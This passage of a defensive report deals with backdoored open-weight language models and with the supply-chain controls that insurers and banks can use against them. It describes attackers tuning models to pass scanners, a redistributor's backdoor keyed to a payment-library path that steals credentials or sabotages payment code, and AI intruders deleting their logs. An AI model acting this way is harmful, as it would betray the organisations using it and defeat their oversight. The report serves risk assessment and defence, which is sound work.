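*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which removes a backdoor's effects without having to detect the backdoor. The user asks the model several random questions, then combines its responses to get the answer to their actual question.

Suppose a program that adds numbers gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and has the program calculate *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the results, which cancels out *u*. An attacker who made the program fail on a particular *x* and *y* can't predict which sums the user will ask for. Repeating this with different values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

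The researchers proved that similar methods can neutralise backdoors without access to the weights, provided the correct answers come close to following certain mathematical patterns, such as linear or polynomial functions. Insurance claims don't follow such patterns, so the insurer has no obvious way to split a question about a flooded kitchen into random questions and add up the answers.

For language models, the nearest practical equivalent is further training. Huang and colleagues, for example, planted a second backdoor and then trained the model to ignore it. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

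### What a clean scan entitles an adopter to believe

A clean result should make the insurer more confident only to the extent that the scanner would have found the backdoor. If *m* is the share of backdoors that the scanner misses and *f* is its false-alarm rate, then:

odds after a clean scan = odds before × *m* / (1 − *f*)

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model contains a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of the 41 backdoored models that wrote a fixed sentence, so its miss rate, *m*, is about 12%. If its false-positive rate, *f*, is 1%, a clean scan reduces the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 8,100.

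That calculation applies only to backdoors like the ones in the test. A patient adversary can download a published scanner, run it privately and keep changing the model until it passes. For such a model, *m* is close to 1, so a clean scan barely changes the odds.

The insurer can therefore consider its model less likely to contain a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger. This is useful because a careless attacker may not hide one well. The scan should cover the version staff will use, including any quantization and adapters. If the insurer has the original weights, it should also compare its model's outputs with the original's on its own ordinary tasks. In Bulut's experiment, this took only twelve short runs for each model checked.

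## Which gaps in adopting organisations make these attacks practical?

The insurer can't be certain its model is safe, even after checking hashes and signatures and running scans. How much this matters depends on the insurer's decisions, because a backdoored model can do little harm unless a company adopts it, gives it useful access and fails to notice what it does.

Two studies examined how people who build software with downloaded models make some of these decisions. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as unsafe. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 developers who use models from Hugging Face and 50 people who publish them there. Neither study looked inside companies, and banks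 and insurers may be more careful than the average GitHub project. Only about 5% of the model users invited to the survey answered it.

### Choosing a model

In the survey, more users called a model's size (40.3%), documentation (37.5%) or licence (34.7%) critical to their choice than its downloads (13.9%) or likes (8.3%). These answers suggest that trusting what publishers write about their own models is a bigger problem than adopters' reputed habit of picking the most downloaded one. However, people may underestimate how much popularity sways them, since hubs show popular models first.

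The most common way for surveyed users to verify the base model, the original from which a version was made, was to check the tags and documentation that the publisher supplies on the hub (40.0%). Another 24.2% relied on the organisation's reputation, and only 14.7% audited the model or inspected its weights. The false privacy filter would have passed a documentation check, because the attacker had copied OpenAI's documentation. Asked for their top three risks, 42.1% of users chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims, and only 18.9% chose security flaws in the weights or code.

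A publisher's safety scores are weak evidence that a model is safe. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security advice, describes a scenario close to the insurer's in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* (2025). An attacker fine-tunes a popular model to do well at insurance work and on safety benchmarks, but gives it narrowly targeted triggers. The attacker can keep adjusting the model until it passes any published benchmark, so the insurer should write its own test questions and keep them private.

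The most useful decision at this stage is to quantize the developer's own release in-house, so that the insurer doesn't also have to trust a third party's quantized copy.

### Recording which models are in use

When news breaks about a malicious model, the insurer has to find out whether it runs that model. This can be hard because an employee may have downloaded a copy to a laptop, or a supplier may have built the model into a product under another name, as Anysphere did with Moonshot's model.

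Software can also bring in a model that nobody at the company chose. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of distilbert-student, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. The model's name appears in 449 public repositories, including that of activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks. Activepieces uses the model in a Hugging Face plug-in and publishes container images built from that code. A company that installs activepieces might never think to list the model among those it uses.

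Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 repositories. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the most referenced model is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests, and a model can be flagged without anyone having meant harm. But they show how far a questionable model can spread. Few users could follow that spread, since only 31.4% of those surveyed had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

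The standard remedy is a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a program. A version for AI, often called an AIBOM, also lists models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 elements that an AIBOM should contain at minimum, including each model's name, version, producer, licence, ancestry and file hash.

None of the 50 is specifically for quantization, adapters or chat templates, so an adopter of open-weight models should add them. For each model, the insurer could record:

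- the exact commit and the hash of every file, including the template and any adapters
- who quantized it, from which original and with which settings
- where it runs, and which data and tools it can reach
- who tested it, when, and which version they tested

A bill of materials is reliable only if its author is honest, since a malicious redistributor could supply one that correctly names the original model and gives the correct hash of the altered file. The tools that produce these documents also have a poor reputation. One user in the survey complained that "most tools generate hallucinated or incomplete data". The insurer's own list won't detect a backdoor either, but it can reduce a search from a week to an hour.

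### Testing again after an update

If the insurer tests a model carefully but then accepts updates automatically, it may soon be running a model that nobody has tested. The Mir2k account exploited this by adding malicious templates to models it had already published.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for signs that developers check the models they load. Their software took 1,156 Python files that named a flagged model, extracted the steps between the model's name and the function that downloads or loads it, and searched for patterns that recurred across projects. None of the recurring patterns included a hash check or any other check of the model's origin. When the code tested a condition before loading, it did so for a practical reason, such as checking whether a copy was already on the disk. The method could have missed an unusually careful project, and a company might check its files outside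 the Python code.

Some developers had also given up protection. In 48 places, their code explicitly allowed the model's own Python files to run, and in another 261 it turned off a safeguard against unsafe files or didn't request it. The second figure probably overstates the problem, since recent versions of PyTorch restrict pickle files by default. Both counts concern code that runs when a model is loaded, and none of the models in this part of the study was flagged for a backdoor.

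Neither study measured how many organisations repeat their tests after an update. The Australian government's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from seven other countries endorse, advises organisations to keep a register of approved model versions and to test each new one before using it. The insurer should treat a new template, adapter or quantization as a new version, because each can change how the model behaves.

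Once the insurer has automated its tests, it can repeat them with little effort. The tests should catch a clumsy change or an honest mistake, but a backdoor with a rare trigger could pass them every time.

### Giving the model access

A developer who logs in to Hugging Face from a program often leaves an access token on the computer in plain text. Any other program the developer runs can then read it. Neither study counted how many people store tokens this way, but attackers evidently expect to find them. The malware in LiteLLM, the Shai-Hulud worm and the AI agent's fake Llama model all searched for stored credentials.

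A server that runs a public model usually doesn't need a token, especially if the company keeps its own copy of the files. If a token is necessary, it should expire soon and allow only downloads. Permission to publish belongs in a separate, better-protected system. If an agent has to use a password, another program can hold it and make the request for the agent, so that the password never reaches the model.

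Agents often run under an employee's account, so they can reach everything that employee can. Shifat and colleagues found excessive permissions in a fifth of the security advisories they examined closely, but those were software flaws, so they give only a rough indication of how companies set up their agents. The theft from Binance showed what an intruder could do with a broadly connected internal tool.

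The insurer can give its assistant a separate account that can read only the claims the assistant is working on and can't approve payments. A person should confirm any action that is hard to undo. These confirmations work only if they are rare, because someone who has to approve a hundred harmless requests a day will stop reading them.

Serving software also needs no internet access once it has its files, but many servers can contact any address by default. A model connected to tools can then send data straight to the attacker. Blocking web traffic alone isn't enough, because an attacker can hide data in domain-name lookups, as JFrog's password-stealing adapter did. The insurer should block all outgoing traffic, including lookups, and allow only the addresses the assistant needs. Data can still leave through an approved address, as the fake Llama model's uploads to Hugging Face showed.

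This is harder for an agent that has to search the web. The safest arrangement is to run that agent on a separate system with no access to customers' data.

### Watching what it does

Many companies would notice if their assistant stopped working, but not if it occasionally did something beyond its task. The Australian government and its partners recommend monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, partly because unusual outputs could reveal a backdoor. For an agent, recording each tool request is at least as important.

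False alarms limit how much agent activity a company can review. If the insurer's agents made 10,000 calls a day, the SilentCall monitor's error rate of 1.73% would produce about 173 false alarms, enough to fill one person's day. A few narrow rules would be easier to manage, such as raising an alarm when an agent contacts a new address, opens a file of credentials or runs a command before the user has asked for anything.

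Logs are also the only practical way to find out later what a backdoored model did. Organisations should store them where the agent can't change them, since the AI intruders at Hugging Face spent part of their last day removing traces of their activity.

### Replacing a model

A public warning doesn't stop people from using a component. Many people were still downloading vulnerable versions of Transformers months after the fix, and Nguyen and colleagues found public code using models that already carried public warnings.

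Anyone who removes a model also has to deal with the models made from it. Nguyen and colleagues counted 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones. Of the 24 based on distilbert-student, only four had moved to safetensors. When users in the survey suspected a flaw in a base model, they relied more on testing how their applications behaved than on tracing which applications depended on the model. Testing may catch a visible bias, but a backdoored model would usually behave normally in the tests.

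Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the lack of a way to roll back among the typical weaknesses of deployed systems. A removal plan for the insurer might have five steps:

1. Switch to a replacement that it has already tested.
2. Find every copy of the old model, including those in containers, on laptops and inside fine-tuned versions.
3. Change every password and key the model could have read.
4. Review the payments, messages and code that the model produced or influenced.
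5. Keep the files and logs for investigators.

The replacement should come from a different source, since the previous version from the same redistributor might contain the same backdoor. Practising the switch once is also worthwhile, because a deeply embedded model like DoorDash's can take months to replace.

### A bank and a patient redistributor

Suppose a bank's programmers use a coding agent built on a quantized open-weight model. The redistributor who quantized it has published accurate conversions for eighteen months, answers users' questions and fixes broken templates quickly. The bank tested the model properly before adopting it in the twelfth month.

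In the eighteenth month, the redistributor publishes an "improved" version of the model. Before quantizing it, the redistributor had fine-tuned it to behave differently whenever a file path contains the name of a payment library that several banks use. In one variant of the attack, the agent then reads a programmer's credentials and sends them to the redistributor. In another, it changes one character in the code so that certain payments avoid a limit.

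| Control | Theft of credentials | Sabotage of code |
|---|---|---|
| Quantizing the developer's own weights | Stops it | Stops it |
| Pinning the tested version | Stops it until the bank updates | Stops it until the bank updates |
| The redistributor's signature or bill of materials | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Restoring the developer's chat template | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Ordinary tests after the update | Probably do nothing | Probably do nothing |
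| Comparing outputs with the developer's original | Might reveal it | Less likely to reveal it |
| Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach | Stops it | Does nothing |
| Blocking outgoing traffic, including lookups | Stops the direct route | Does nothing |
| Independent review of all code | Does little | Limits it |
| The bank's own inventory and removal plan | Limit it | Limit it |

The redistributor can get past controls that depend on reputation because it has done eighteen months of good work. The bank could still prevent the theft, even without discovering the backdoor, by using a closed network or an agent that has no credentials to steal.

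Sabotage is harder to stop because writing code is the agent's job. A reviewer might easily miss a one-character change. The bank should at least not use the same model to review the code, since the backdoor could affect the review as well. A better check would be to have a person or an unrelated model write tests for the payment limits. The bank needs these tests anyway, because honest programmers also make such mistakes.

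Giving the update to a small group first would help only if that group worked on payments. Anyone else could use the new version for months without encountering the trigger.

### Current official guidance

Most official advice is voluntary, and more of it covers keeping records and checking files than what a model does when it runs.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials should cover AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). CISA also helped write the G7 list, and in July 2026 it and its partners updated the general requirements for software in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 group warns that a bill of materials isn't enough on its own and has to be connected to tools that look for known flaws. The group also considered an entry for how independently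 a system can act, which would help show how much damage a compromise could do, but left it out.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners issued guidance on deploying AI systems securely in April 2024 and on protecting the data that AI systems use in May 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025).

The NSA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) are also among the agencies behind the eight-country guidance, which links most of its risks to a catalogue of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency. The guidance is the most useful of these documents for an adopter because it recommends file formats that can't run code, minimal permissions for software, and a plan for incidents in the AI supply chain. It also points out that a hash can't reveal changes someone made before publishing a file,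 which is the problem the bank faces.

The agencies suggest compressing or fine-tuning a model to disrupt anything hidden in it. This can work, but researchers have also built models whose backdoors appear only after quantization, a form of compression. An adopter who follows the advice should test the model again afterwards.

| Document | Status | What it asks for | What it leaves open for open-weight models |
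|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements | Voluntary | Hash, version, producer and ancestry of each model | Separate entries for quantization, adapters and templates |
| Eight-country guidance | Voluntary | Safe formats, approved versions, repeated tests, an incident plan | How to judge a redistributor's quantized copy |
| OWASP | Voluntary | Inventory, hashes, signatures, attack tests for the planned use | How much testing is enough |
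| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Binding on makers of products | Care in choosing and integrating components | How to check weights |

OWASP covers adapters and conversion services more directly than the government documents do, and it states that published models come with no strong assurance of their origin.

### What the law requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Most of its duties begin on 11 December 2027. Under the European Commission's non-binding guidance of July 2026, the Act covers software that a user downloads or installs, but usually not software that runs only on the provider's servers, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

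The insurer's internal assistant and the bank's coding agent would therefore fall outside the Act. That might change if the bank put a model into an app for its customers. Noerr's *EU-Kommission konkretisiert den Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance covers when banking apps count as products.

A company that sells a product containing an open-weight model takes on most of the responsibility. The law firm CMS, in *AI in every product*, considers such a company a manufacturer under the Act. It also treats fine-tuning as a strong sign that a company has substantially modified a product, which would make that company a manufacturer too. The redistributor may have no comparable duties, because free and open-source software that nobody makes money from generally isn't "placed on the market".

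This exemption may not apply to model weights. The Act defines free and open-source software by its openly shared source code, and most open-weight developers don't publish the equivalent. The recitals that set out this definition don't mention weights.

In Article 13(5), the European Union (2024) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free ones, "do not compromise the cybersecurity of the product". The article doesn't specify how. That is reasonable for ordinary software, which engineers have established ways of checking, but with model weights a manufacturer could do everything experts recommend and still ship a backdoor. It also isn't settled whether the required bill of materials must cover models, though CMS thinks it "presumably" will have to.

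Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A company without an inventory would struggle to meet the first deadline. CMS puts the maximum penalty for breaking the Act at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover.

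According to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026), a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a third-party component must also inform whoever maintains it. If the flaw were a deliberate backdoor, this might warn the attacker.

Manufacturers must also normally handle security flaws for at least five years. A manufacturer with a backdoored model may have to replace it entirely, rather than correct a few lines of code as developers of ordinary software often can.

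Banks and insurers in the EU have separate duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which governs how financial companies manage IT risks. Orrick reports that the Commission may later explain how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with that law and the AI Act.

### What can a small organisation afford?

A bank can assign a team to this work, but a company with ten employees may have one person who looks after all its computers. If that person had to maintain a 50-element document for every model, the documents would probably go out of date within weeks. Neither the G7 list nor the eight-country guidance estimates what its recommendations would cost.

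Some of the best controls take little effort. A small company could keep a one-page list of its models, use only safetensors or GGUF files from the original developer where these exist, pin the versions it has tested, and run the models without internet access or stored passwords. Most of this takes a few days to set up and little time afterwards. Quantizing a model in-house is also much easier than training one and mainly requires enough storage for the full-size file.

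Limiting what a model can reach costs less than backdoor scanning, constant monitoring or special training to remove backdoors, and the results are more certain. It is usually the better choice for a small company. A small company that can't limit access, for example because it wants an agent to manage e-mail and payments with no one checking, probably can't afford to run that agent safely.

Paying for a hosted model would remove much of the technical work. But CMS points out that using a commercial provider shifts the risk without eliminating it, since attackers can still hide instructions in the text the model reads.

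Small organisations would benefit most from safer defaults, because they often use software without changing its settings. Nguyen and colleagues found that many AI frameworks rely on the same few functions to download and load models. Package managers already have tools that warn developers about known flaws, but the team found no equivalent warning when a program loads a flagged model. If the maintainers of those functions added such a warning, it would reach companies that don't know what a bill of materials is.
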